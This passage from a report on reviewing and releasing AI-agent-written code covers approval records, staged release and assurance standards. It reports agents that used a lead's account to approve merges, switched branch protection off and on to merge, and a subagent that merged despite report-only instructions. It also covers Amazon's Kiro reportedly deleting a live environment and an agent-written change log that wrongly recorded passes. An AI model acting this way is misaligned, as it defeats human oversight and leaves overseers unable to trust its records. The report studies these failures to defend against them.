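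Manji then compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. For 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only valid approval came from the technical lead's account, and an agent had submitted each of them. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried signs of agent work. For these 57, GitHub's history shows one engineer approving another's work, although an agent had apparently helped write the change and another agent had submitted the approval.

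Manji made some of the 71 approval decisions and had an agent pass them on, and left others to agents instructed to review critically. Nobody recorded which were which, so it is now impossible to tell whether the number of changes that no person decided to accept is small or close to 71.

The other 192 merges relied on the two engineers' approvals, but these merges aren't a reliable human comparison group. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, and one engineer said in a survey that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided what to post. GitHub records an approval the same way whether a person read the change, checked an agent's findings or had no part in it.

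The record of an approval can also omit the reviewer's conditions. Just after the study period, the same engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. The lead's account merged both without the fix because GitHub had recorded ordinary approvals. Reviewers who want something done before a merge should request changes instead of approving.

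The 27% can't serve as an estimate for other firms, because Bashi AI is one small firm and the enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji also directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, manages the two engineers who answered the survey, and wrote the paper with AI assistance. No auditor has assessed the evidence. The underlying problem can still occur at other firms, because any platform will credit an agent's actions to a person if the agent uses that person's login. At Bashi AI, the lead's account made 317 merges after September 27, and Manji traced 310 of them to agents or their scripts. Chung and Hassan's method would have counted all 317 as human.

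### Checking each merge against the records

Manji didn't rely on GitHub having enforced the rule, and recomputed the result for every merge. The method works for any team on GitHub:

1. Find the last revision of the pull request before the merge.
2. List the approvals that accounts other than the author's submitted before the merge. Leave out any approval that was later dismissed or that the same reviewer replaced with a newer review.
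3. Confirm that at least one of these approvals names the last revision.
4. List every run of the required check on that revision that started before the merge.
5. Take the run that started most recently, and confirm that it passed and had finished before the merge.

A merge satisfies the rule only if it passes steps 3 and 5. Step 4 requests every run because GitHub returns only the latest one by default. If the check failed, somebody merged anyway, and a rerun passed an hour later, a script that checked only the latest run would report a pass.

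The results for the merges that caused trouble at Bashi AI show what the method can find:

| Merges | Approval of the merged revision before the merge | Required check on that revision |
|---|---|---|
| Three on October 1 | None | Had failed before the merge |
| One on October 1 | None | No run had started before the merge |
| Six into working branches, October 14 | Only of an earlier revision | Started 8 to 11 minutes after the merge |
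| The combined change into the main branch, October 14 | Yes | Passed 14 seconds before the merge |

On October 1, the firm had temporarily stopped enforcing its rule, so the merge script was the only remaining safeguard. After somebody reran a failed job, the script read a combined status for the whole pull request instead of the result of the required check. It therefore treated the tests as passed and merged four changes, which the firm's change log recorded as green. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day, so the changes may have been fine. But anyone who relied on the log would have wrongly believed that all four had passed the required check.

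The October 14 merges involved a redesign of the product's interface, which agents had built as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the one below it. Only the bottom one was set to merge into the main branch. An engineer approved all eight, and an agent then merged the top seven downward, one into the next, in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below, so the engineer's approval of that pull request was now recorded against an old revision, and the tests hadn't yet run on the new one. Only the topmost pull request, which no merge had changed, had both an approval and a test run for its current revision.

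All six checks later passed, and the merges didn't break the firm's rule, which covered only the main branch and the production branch, which is the one that goes live. The rule worked when the combined change reached the main branch. GitHub dismissed the outdated approval, the engineer approved the new revision, and the check passed on it. Combining a stack of changes before reviewing the result is reasonable, but it is still unclear whether anyone read the whole result, since it had 1,325 changed lines in 56 files and the engineer had already approved the parts.

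For Bashi AI's 786 pull requests, the method needs about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a firm could run it every night. The method doesn't identify who decided to approve a change, so all 71 agent-submitted approvals passed. It also doesn't examine what the required check contains. On October 8, Bashi AI added a test of row-level security, which controls which database records each user may see, but that test runs only after the merge. A firm that handles confidential documents might assume that a green check includes such a test.

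### How agents switched the rule off

An agent that uses an administrator's account can change the branch protection settings as well as approve and merge. On September 25, one agent at Bashi AI extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another agent lifted that requirement, merged nine pull requests with the help of its subagents, and restored the requirement two hours after lifting it. In the following week, agents switched enforcement off for individual merges and back on straight afterwards, in one case after ten seconds.

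In the transition period, 17 merges into the main or production branch broke the firm's rule. Thirteen received approval afterwards, and four never did. All but one took place under a recorded emergency change to fix security problems. CC8.1's points of focus provide for emergencies, and Manji expects an auditor to treat late approval under a documented emergency procedure differently from no approval.

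Once an agent has restored the settings, they no longer show that there was a gap. GitHub's audit log might have shown it, but the firm's plan didn't include API access to that log. Manji had to reconstruct the history from the change log and the transcripts. Agents had helped write the change log, which wrongly recorded that the four merges had passed their checks, and Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days. A firm that may need change logs or transcripts as evidence should archive them where its agents can't edit them.

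Written instructions didn't prevent such actions. In August, an agent session started a subagent for a research task. The subagent merged two pull requests despite explicit instructions to only report back. The firm found out from a routine query, not from the subagent's report. The team later wrote down 45 corrections as standing rules for its agents, but 35 of them had no technical control to enforce them.

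### Remedies, most of them untested

Manji proposes a list of remedies, but Bashi AI had tried few of them by the time of writing:

| Remedy | What it would have changed at Bashi AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent role its own account | The history would show what agents did | Untested |
| Count only approvals from named people | An agent's approval wouldn't satisfy the rule | Untested |
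| Let only people change protection settings | Agents couldn't have switched the rule off | Untested |
| Extend the rule to working branches, if their merges need evidence | GitHub would have blocked the six merges | Untested |
| Make merge scripts read the required check on the exact revision | The script wouldn't have merged the four failures | In use |
| Recompute the evidence for every merge on a schedule | The firm would have noticed exceptions sooner | Run once |

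**Separate accounts** for AI agents are the basis for several of the other measures. GitHub already provides one for its own agent. *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (GitHub, 2026) explains that each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, with a permanent link to the session log. A reviewer or auditor can then see who asked for the change and what the agent did.

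Giving an agent a separate account doesn't stop it from approving changes, because the GitHub permission that allows it to open pull requests also allows it to submit reviews. The approval rule has to exclude agents. Manji suggests listing only people in the code-owners file, which names who must approve changes to each part of the code. That file is in the repository too, so it should name a person who must approve changes to it.

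**Counting only approvals from people** also requires that agents can't use people's logins. If an engineer's computer stores a GitHub login that the engineer's agents can use, an agent can approve changes as that engineer. Manji therefore wants approval to come through an account that no agent can access. Engineers could do this by approving only from a separate device or by confirming each approval with a physical security key. Both add a few seconds to every approval, which is a small delay for a high-tier change.

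The bigger drawback is the time required of the lead. Spending 12 minutes on each of the 71 changes would have taken Manji about 14 hours over the two weeks. The two engineers could have done some of the reviews for each other, but they were already handling most of the approvals.

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who asks Copilot for a change can't supply a required approval for it, so another reviewer has to. This rule wouldn't have prevented the 71 approvals, because each came from a second account and the rule doesn't establish that a person was using that account.

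Allowing only people to change protection settings would close the most serious gap. Agents could still open pull requests and merge approved ones. A person who suspends a protection rule in an emergency should record when, why and for which change, in a log on a system that the agents can't write to.

**Evidence tied to a revision** means storing the approval, the check result and the merge together with the identifier of the version each one applies to. This creates some extra work. At Bashi AI, GitHub dismissed at least one approval on 25% of pull requests in the last two periods because the code had changed since the review. Of the 106 dismissals, 29 came from merging the latest main branch into the pull request. One engineer described re-approving an unchanged diff as "close to zero effort". Such easy re-approval may teach reviewers to click without looking, so it would help if the platform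 showed exactly what had changed since the last approval.

None of this records the decision itself. The person who made it can do that in a short statement. For the shop's discount, it might read: "I accept revision a41f9c2. I read the diff and the list of past orders whose totals changed." This is more useful than a bare approval because it specifies what the person claims to have checked. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant that they had validated the agents' findings, not that they had read every line. That may be an acceptable standard, but customers and auditors should be able to find out about it. An agent may draft the statement, but the statement counts as independent evidence only if the person submits it through an account no agent can use.

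When a low-tier change merges without a human reading it, an honest record names the AI reviewer. Copilot's reviews now include an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, though GitHub doesn't count this as an approval by itself. The organization could store the assessment with the change's risk tier and the version of the AI reviewer's instructions. An auditor may still object to merging these changes without human review, but won't mistake the AI's decision for a person's.

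As of October 19, Bashi AI's agents were still using the lead's account. Manji planned to give them their own identity before the audit and to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in the firm's description of its system. Disclosure mattered because 43 of the 71 merges had already reached production, where Manji expected the auditor to look.

### When the standard requires two people

Under CC8.1, the firm chooses its own controls. SLSA's *Source* requirements, part of a framework for protecting software from tampering, are more specific. At the highest of their four levels, two "trusted persons", defined as humans, must agree to every change to a protected branch. Their approval must cover the final revision, and approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another. The engineer's fresh approval of the combined change on October 14 fits this rule. Nobody can show that a second person agreed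 in the 71 cases where an agent submitted the approval, so those approvals don't establish that the two-person requirement was met.

Giving agents their own accounts makes this requirement harder to satisfy. An engineer who submits a change counts as one of the two people, and a reviewer counts as the other. An agent isn't a person, so a change it submits needs two human reviewers. If the shop applied this to its 96 reviewed changes a week, a second half-hour review of each would double the review time from 48 hours to 96. The requirements seem to allow the engineer who directed the agent to be one of the two reviewers. That would add less work, since a careful engineer should read the change before it is submitted anyway, but the shop would need a platform that counts that engineer's approval.

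SLSA lets a firm exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates outside components. The robot must work in explicitly defined contexts, and it must be set up so that no single person can influence its identity or code. A coding agent that follows one engineer's instructions probably doesn't qualify, because that engineer could tell it to approve almost anything.

The framework also lets a firm claim a control only from the point when it began to apply continuously, so any lapse restarts that period. By that standard, Bashi AI couldn't count any approvals from before the control's last known suspension, at the start of October. It would still have to show that no agent had switched the control off again for ten seconds since then.

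## Releasing changes in stages and learning from incidents

Some faulty changes will get past both the tests and the reviewers, even when the approval record is complete. A firm therefore also has to limit the harm these changes do after the merge and find out how they got through. Published incident reports can help, but many leave out who wrote the faulty code or which checks it had passed.

### How to read an incident report

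CrowdStrike makes security software that runs on customers' computers and regularly downloads files describing new kinds of attack. On July 19, 2024, one of those files crashed Windows computers around the world. The failure had nothing to do with coding agents, but CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) is unusually thorough. It covers the five questions that matter most for judging an acceptance process:

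| Question | CrowdStrike's failure |
|---|---|
| What was the change? | A data file with new attack patterns |
| Who or what wrote it? | The company's detection engineers |
| Which checks passed? | Automated validation of the file, and earlier tests of the feature that used it |
| Which step could have stopped it? | A test that used the 21st field, or a staged release |
| Who says so? | CrowdStrike itself, in a report that admits several mistakes |

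The "21st field" was the last field in this type of file, but the software that read the file supplied only 20 values to compare with the fields. This did no harm for months because every file had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never looked for a 21st value. One of the July patterns required a real comparison in that field. The software tried to read a value that didn't exist, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

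Like CrowdStrike's earlier files, the 12 fixed cases in its automated tests all used the wildcard. A separate program, the validator, then checked the new file before release, but it too was based on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values. Similarly, the agent that misread the returns policy wrote the same misreading into its test.

According to CrowdStrike's preliminary report, the company deployed the July file because it trusted the earlier tests, the validator and its record of successful releases. Four earlier files of this type had worked, but none had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that the field would work. CrowdStrike didn't release the July file in stages. The fault crashed computers soon after they received the file, so a trial on a few hundred machines would almost certainly have exposed it.

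### What happened at Amazon

Amazon's outages are often cited as proof that AI-written code breaks things in production. The public evidence doesn't fit that description well.

In December 2025, a tool that customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, was interrupted for 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarizes Financial Times reporting based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

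Amazon blames a misconfigured role, meaning somebody had access they shouldn't have had. It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorization by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. That may be true, but if the reporting is right, the agent also contributed, because it chose the deletion that the excessive permission made possible.

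Neither account mentions a test suite or a pull request. The agent acted directly on a live system, so the incident provides little evidence about how far passing tests can be trusted. Narrower permissions or a second person's approval could have prevented the incident, and Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

The second case is the series of outages at Amazon's online store in March 2026. In one, the site and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. Amazon attributed this outage to a "software code deployment". The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* then quoted an internal briefing note about a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected a lot of the business. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans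 further back in the loop* (2026) adds that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the note and reported that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

Amazon disputes much of this coverage:

| Point | What the Financial Times reported | What Amazon says |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the store outages | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one factor in a trend of incidents | One recent incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
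| Senior sign-off | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | It introduced no new approval requirement |
| AWS | Its cloud business had at least two incidents linked to AI coding assistants | The store incidents didn't involve AWS, and no second event affected it |

Some of these statements could be true together. In the one incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the engineer made the change by hand, it was AI-assisted but not AI-written. The two sides may also be counting different incidents. The briefing note described a trend over several months, while Amazon's denial covers the outages reviewed at the meeting, which all happened within about a week. On AWS, Amazon had earlier told the newspaper that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing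 AWS service", which is a narrower claim than saying that nothing happened.

The accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. The newspaper attributes the rule to a briefing note by a named senior vice-president, but *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Amazon's denial that such a rule exists. The executive may have proposed a rule that the company never adopted, or described an existing practice, but nobody outside Amazon can check which is true.

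Many later articles omit the dispute. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the rule as new and settled, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats additional senior reviews as Amazon's response to the outages. Neither offers independent evidence for the rule. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a broader program and includes Amazon's reply. Five articles that report the sign-off rule may therefore all rely on one source, so it is worth checking where each got the claim.

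It remains disputed how much AI contributed to the wider trend and whether Amazon tightened its approvals because of it. But even if the newspaper is right on every point, no public account shows that AI-written code passed its tests and then took the store down. Amazon says its systems let one team's error have a broader impact than it should have, which is the problem staged release is meant to address.

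### Why clear cases are rare

Few public post-mortems from 2026 describe AI-written code that passed its checks and failed in production. The closest case is probably Moonwell, a service that lends cryptocurrency against other cryptocurrency as collateral. Moonwell values the collateral using a component called a price oracle. On February 15, a change to this component caused it to value cbETH, a token worth roughly $2,200, at about $1.12. The change used the token's price in ether, another cryptocurrency, without converting it to dollars.

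The cbETH backing some loans appeared almost worthless, so automated traders could repay small parts of those loans and take the collateral. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, they seized 1,096 cbETH and left Moonwell with about $1.78 million in bad debt. A human contributor submitted the faulty pull request, with Claude Opus 4.6 credited as co-author.

Rekt's *Moonwell*, by anonymous authors, says that GitHub's Copilot and human reviewers had reviewed the change and that 99.1% of votes had favored it. There were also tests, but none checked whether the price was plausible. Claude's contributions included a check that the price was greater than zero, which a price of $1.12 passes.

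This comes close to a false pass, but nobody has shown that Claude wrote the faulty part. The contributions that Rekt attributes to Claude don't include the missing conversion, although Rekt later says that the AI made the error. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also relies on the co-author credit, which shows that Claude worked on the change but not who wrote each line.

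Anthropic's post-mortem *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in a change released on March 26. The change was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug took 15 days to fix. The post-mortem doesn't specify whether a person or Claude wrote the code.

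Claude may well have written the code, since it accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's merged code by August. At that share, AI would cause most of the company's bugs even if its code were no worse than people's. A single incident in AI-written code is therefore almost no evidence of whether agents make more mistakes than people, which can only be judged by comparing their error rates.

Other reports give even less detail. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026) describes a firm that dismissed a developer after AI-generated code brought down its production system. It does not name the firm or describe the faulty change or the checks that change had passed, so readers can learn little from it.

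Public records make it difficult to tell which code an AI wrote. For example, fewer than 2% of the commits by OpenAI's Codex carry any sign of the agent. To trace code to its origin, a firm needs the transcripts of its agents' sessions. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, could do this for a 21,000-line tool written entirely by Claude because the full transcripts were available. In 14.3% of the cases where Claude generated code, it made a real error that its own tests caught before the code was committed. The commit history showed none of these errors, so public records also leave out many of the cases where tests catch errors.

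Companies also have reasons to be vague about an agent's role in an incident. Amazon and Anthropic both sell coding agents, and any firm may worry about lawsuits. Many engineering teams write post-mortems that avoid blaming individuals. This encourages people to be open, but the post-mortems can leave out whether an agent wrote the change. A firm can keep that approach and still record which tool wrote the change, which model the tool used, and which checks passed.

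### Measuring the faults that get through

An escaped defect is a fault that somebody finds only after the change was merged or released. One way to estimate how common these are is to count the merged changes that soon need a fix. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, did this for popular open-source projects in the AIDev dataset. They counted a later pull request as a fix if it met these conditions:

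1. It was merged into the same project within 30 days.
2. The dataset classified it as a bug fix.
3. It edited at least one of the same files, not counting routine ones such as changelogs.
4. It corrected the specific change that had been merged earlier.

The last condition takes judgment. Two of the researchers labeled a sample, and an AI model labeled the rest. One of the researchers rechecked 60 pairs that the model had counted as fixes and confirmed 54 of them.

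Within the shared study period, 3.68% of 2,012 agent changes needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. In projects with both kinds of change, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). At the overall rates, about nine of the online shop's 240 weekly changes would need a fix if agents wrote them all, compared with about six if people did.

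Agents may not have introduced more faults, though. Agents opened 69.6% of the fixes to their own changes. Fixing a fault takes little effort with an agent, so teams that use agents may repair small faults that other teams would leave alone. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. The changes date from the first half of 2025, so current agents could do better.

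Both rates are probably too low, because the method misses fixes that took more than 30 days or were made in a different file. They also count a misspelled label and a broken checkout equally. Since the study isn't limited to changes that had passed CI, it measures what gets through each project's usual process rather than how often tests are wrong.

Two other findings can help a firm decide when to watch its changes and which ones to watch most closely. Half of the 30-day total appeared within the first week. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, among agent changes in the same project that touched a similar number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Commits aren't the same as failed attempts, but this fits the earlier example in which changes that took many tries to pass were more likely to be wrong. Changes that needed a lot of rework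 deserve closer attention once they are merged.

A firm can calculate its own rate by dividing the number of changes that later led to a fix, a revert or an incident by the number it merged. It should count only problems that appear within 30 days of each merge and leave out changes merged less than 30 days ago. A common way to find the change that introduced a fault is to look up which change last edited the lines that the fix corrected. Leith notes that this method can wrongly identify a change that only reformatted those lines, so an engineer should confirm the serious cases.

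Small differences take a long time to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 3.68% and 2.34%, a firm needs about 2,500 changes from agents and as many from people. If agents wrote half of the shop's changes, that would take about five months. Better monitoring can also raise the measured rate while the code stays the same. The firm should therefore report serious faults separately, because somebody usually notices those.

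Each serious fault should also lead to a new check. Moonwell had lost money in November 2025 when an oracle valued one token at about 1.65 million ether, according to Rekt. A rule that rejected implausible prices would have addressed both that failure and the one in February. A firm can also rerun its AI reviewer on the faulty change. When Anthropic did this for the session bug, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given access to the other relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't find it. Anthropic has since started giving its reviewer that access. However, a test on one known bug is weak evidence about whether the reviewer will catch the next one, and Anthropic estimated that its automated checks would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents.

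### Testing between merge and release

CI usually tests a pull request before it is merged, but other changes may reach the main branch between the test and the merge. Suppose one agent renames the shop's `shipping_cost` function and updates every place that uses it. Another agent adds a gift-wrapping page that calls the function by its old name. Each change passes its tests alone, but the shop breaks when they are combined. The more changes a team has open at once, the more often this can happen.

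A merge queue prevents this by testing each change together with those ahead of it before adding it to the main branch. Teams that don't use one can run the whole suite on the main branch after each merge and block the release until it passes. At this point they can also run tests that are too slow for every pull request. The shop's slow tests might place orders in a full copy of the shop, simulate a busy holiday, and restore the database from a backup.

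These tests should use the exact build that customers will get. At Anthropic, an unrelated change to how the product displayed Claude's thinking hid the session bug in most command-line sessions, even when the team tested external builds. An experiment that ran only inside the company also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version.

The team can also send copies of real requests to the new version and discard its answers. This exposes crashes and slow responses without affecting customers. This method works better for pages that only display information than for those that change something, because a copied request must not charge a card or send an email.

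### Releasing to a few users first

A staged release gives a change to a small share of users or machines and widens it only if measurements stay normal. CrowdStrike adopted a typical version of this process after its failure. It first sends a new file to a small test group, often called a canary, and then to larger groups, waiting at each step to collect data. If there is a problem, the company withdraws the file. Customers can now also choose when and where they receive these updates.

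How long each stage should last depends on how rare a fault the firm wants to catch. Suppose a large service handles a million requests an hour and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to the new version. A fault that affects 1 request in 10,000 will then cause one failure an hour on average. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n requests is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n. After one hour this is about 63%, and after three hours it is 95%, which is the rule of three again. Sending a larger share gets there sooner:

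| Share sent to the new version | Average failures per hour | Time for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 30 hours |
| 1% | 1 | 3 hours |
| 10% | 10 | 18 minutes |
| 100% | 100 | Under 2 minutes |

In every row, it takes about 30,000 requests to notice the fault, and three of them fail on average. A small first stage therefore reduces only the number of failures that occur while the team responds. If it takes half an hour to find the cause and withdraw the change, about 50 more requests will fail after a full release, compared with usually one or none with a 1% first stage.

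The calculation assumes that somebody recognizes the first failure as new, but most services have some errors all the time. If the old version fails on 1 request in 1,000, the new version will have about 11 failures an hour instead of 10, and nobody will notice the difference in three hours. At 1% of traffic, it would take nearly five days to detect the difference reliably (with a 95% chance of catching the fault and a 5% chance of a false alarm). Counting each type of error separately helps a lot, because a new error message stands out immediately.

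Another problem for small firms is that they have too few orders for a staged release to reveal rare faults quickly. The online shop takes 50,000 orders a month, so a fault that affects one order in 10,000 would occur about five times a month. If only 1% of orders went through the new version, the fault would occur about once every 20 months. The shop can use a staged release to catch a broken checkout, but for rare faults it would do better to run its 100,000 past orders through both versions before release.

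Some faults don't cause errors. When the shop's software refuses a valid return because it counts from the wrong date, the page loads normally and the customer gets a polite refusal. To catch this, the team would need to watch the share of returns that the shop refuses. For each change in the medium or high risk tier, the author could name one measurement that would shift if the change were wrong. Faults that depend on time also need a longer stage. Nobody would see the returns fault on the first day unless some customers were in the last week of their 30 days from delivery.

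Agents make staged release harder because they produce so many changes. The shop merges about 48 changes each working day. If each needed a three-hour first stage, running them one after another would take 144 hours for a single day's changes. The shop could instead release 16 changes together three times a day, but if a problem appeared, it would have to work out which of the 16 caused it. Overlapping releases are also confusing. At Anthropic, three separate changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline in quality.

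### Switches and automatic rollback

A feature switch (also called a feature flag) is a setting that turns new code on or off without another release. The shop could release its new discount with the switch off, turn it on for 1% of customers, and turn it off within seconds if the totals looked wrong. Switches also help when 16 changes are released together, as in the earlier example. If each change has its own switch and only one change causes the problem, the team can find it in four steps by turning off half of the remaining suspects each time and checking whether the problem stops.

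Google Cloud's outage of June 2025 shows what can happen without a feature flag. In the incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, Google says the faulty code had neither a feature flag nor proper error handling. The failure began when somebody added a policy with blank fields to a database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The code couldn't handle the blanks and crashed repeatedly in every region.

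New data, rather than new code, triggered this incident and the one at CrowdStrike. At Moonwell, the trigger was a change to the price settings. Firms often release settings and data to everyone at once because these changes seem less risky than code changes. But a coding agent can edit them as easily as anything else in the repository, so they need the same risk tiers and staged release as code.

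The team has to test the software with each switch on and with it off. Ten independent switches produce 1,024 combinations, too many for any team to test, so the team should remove each switch once the change it controls has proved reliable. Agents can do much of this work, but removing a switch is itself a change that needs testing.

Automatic rollback returns users to the old version when a measurement crosses a limit. It is most useful at night or when a failure spreads faster than people can respond. The firm should compare the old and new versions over the same hours, with users assigned to them at random, because errors also rise on busy days. It also has to choose the limits carefully. A system that watches five unrelated measurements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will roll back about 23% of good releases, and engineers will soon start overriding it.

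Rollback also works only if the old version can still run. If the shop deletes its old address columns as part of a release, the previous version has no addresses to read. This is another reason to split up the migration and delete the columns last. The team should practice rolling back before relying on it, preferably with a harmless change.

### What rollback can't undo

Rolling back restores the old code but doesn't reverse what the new code has already done. At Moonwell, monitoring detected the wrong price and the team limited new borrowing, within four minutes according to Rekt. But the seizures continued because correcting the price required a five-day vote and waiting period that nobody could bypass. The delay is meant to prevent hasty or malicious changes, but it also held up this repair. The failure affected 181 users, and The Cryptonomist (2026) describes a plan to compensate them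 from the project's funds and future fees.

CrowdStrike's customers had a similar problem. The company's software loads early when Windows starts, so a computer that had received the bad file could crash again before it downloaded a corrected one. CrowdStrike reports that about 99% of installations of the affected type were back online by July 29, ten days after the bad file was released.

Leaked data is the hardest case because the shop can't undo the leak. If a change lets customers see each other's orders, the shop can close the gap, but it can't make anyone forget what they saw or delete copies they kept. A staged release may not reveal the leak, because the page loads correctly and no error appears. Staging only reduces the number of customers exposed, but an attacker who finds the gap during the first stage may still be able to read everyone's data.

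Corrupted data can sometimes be repaired. Suppose the new version handles 1% of a million hourly requests and saves a wrong delivery date with each one. After three hours, 30,000 records would be wrong. If the service keeps a log of the original values, the firm can restore them. Otherwise, it has to use a backup and work out which later changes were genuine. In either case, other systems may already have copied the wrong dates. Some errors also have effects outside the firm's systems, such as payments to the wrong account, emails to the wrong people and parcels already on their way. For these, the firm can only ask for cooperation or offer compensation.

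For changes that could cause this kind of harm, the firm has to rely mainly on checks before release. It can also make some effects easier to reverse or limit. The shop could hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, hold unusually large refunds for an hour, and cap how many emails a new version may send. In the December incident at Amazon, a rule that stopped any single engineer or agent from deleting a live environment might have prevented the interruption, without anyone having to predict what Kiro would do.

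## Checking the process against assurance standards and law

If nobody can undo the effects of a change, a firm has to decide before release how much evidence is enough. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices have faced this decision for decades, and their industries' assurance standards specify the evidence a firm must produce before anyone relies on its product. Most commercial software is outside the scope of these standards, but European law on cybersecurity and defective products covers a growing share of it.

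### What a standard requires beyond passing tests

Suppose a battery charger keeps switching off because its temperature sensor briefly loses contact. The manufacturer asks a coding agent for a fix. The agent changes the software to use the last good reading whenever the sensor sends none, and adds a test that disconnects the sensor for two seconds. Charging continues during the test, and the whole suite passes. But if the sensor fails permanently while the battery is at 25 °C, the software will keep using that reading however hot the battery gets.

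Assurance standards differ in their details, but most require some version of the following:

1. A written requirement, such as how long the charger may rely on an old reading.
2. Tests traced to each requirement, and a requirement behind each piece of code.
3. Evidence that the tests are thorough.
4. A check by somebody other than the author.
5. Control of the tools, including evidence that the test equipment reports a failure when there is one.
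6. A recorded argument that all of this is enough.

The charger's passing test run contributes very little to this list. The agent's test checks something, but nobody has written down the requirement it is supposed to check.

### The levels of DO-178C

DO-178C is the main document that aviation authorities use to approve software in commercial aircraft. It dates from 2011. The US regulator accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to show that software meets its rules. A firm first works out the worst effect that a failure of the software could have, which determines the software's level. Each level has a number of objectives, and a different person from the author must check some of them:

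| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Lines, decisions, and each condition's own effect |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 | Lines and decisions |
| C | A much smaller safety margin | 62 | 5 | Lines |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a changed flight plan | 26 | 2 | No set measure |
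| E | None | 0 | 0 | None |

From Level C to Level A, DO-178C adds only nine objectives, but the number that require independence rises by 25. As the possible harm grows between these levels, the standard therefore adds few new kinds of evidence and mostly changes who has to check it.

DO-178C predates coding agents. If one engineer directs an agent to write the code and another to check it, the cautious reading of the standard is that the engineer is the author of both, so the check isn't independent. IEEE 1012, a general software verification standard, separates technical, managerial and financial independence. A reviewer at the online shop might form their own understanding of the code but still report to a manager who wants it merged. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) draws on both standards to propose independent assurance for software that agents produce.

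DO-178C's objectives concern how a firm develops and checks software, and the standard doesn't assign the software a failure rate. This fits Butler and Finelli's finding that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash on record has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The software did what its designers intended, but the design was flawed. The safety record also reflects trained pilots, backup systems and decades of accident investigation, so it can't show how much DO-178C contributed.

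### Deriving tests from requirements

Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements and only then measure which code the tests ran. If some code didn't run, they have to find out why. A test may be missing, a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose and need removing. Writing a test just to run that code isn't enough. Engineers would notice the agent's fallback for missing readings at this step, because no requirement calls for it. To keep it, they would have to write a requirement and send it to the people who assess the aircraft's safety, who would probably ask what happens if the sensor never recovers.

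At Level A, the tests must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the measure that isolates each condition's effect on a decision. The charger must stop if the battery is too hot or full:

```
def must_stop(temp_c, volts):
    return temp_c >= 45 or volts >= 4.20
```

The two conditions have four combinations:

| Test | Too hot? | Full? | Correct result | Result if "or" becomes "and" |
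|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 25 °C, 3.90 V | No | No | Keep charging | Keep charging |
| 2: 50 °C, 3.90 V | Yes | No | Stop | Keep charging |
| 3: 25 °C, 4.25 V | No | Yes | Stop | Keep charging |
| 4: 50 °C, 4.25 V | Yes | Yes | Stop | Stop |

Tests 1 and 4 reach both outcomes and make each condition true once and false once. They still pass if the agent writes "and" instead of "or", which would let the charger keep heating a half-full battery at 50 °C. This pair does not satisfy MC/DC. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in temperature and have different results, so they show the effect of temperature. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for voltage, so tests 1, 2 and 3 together are enough to meet it.

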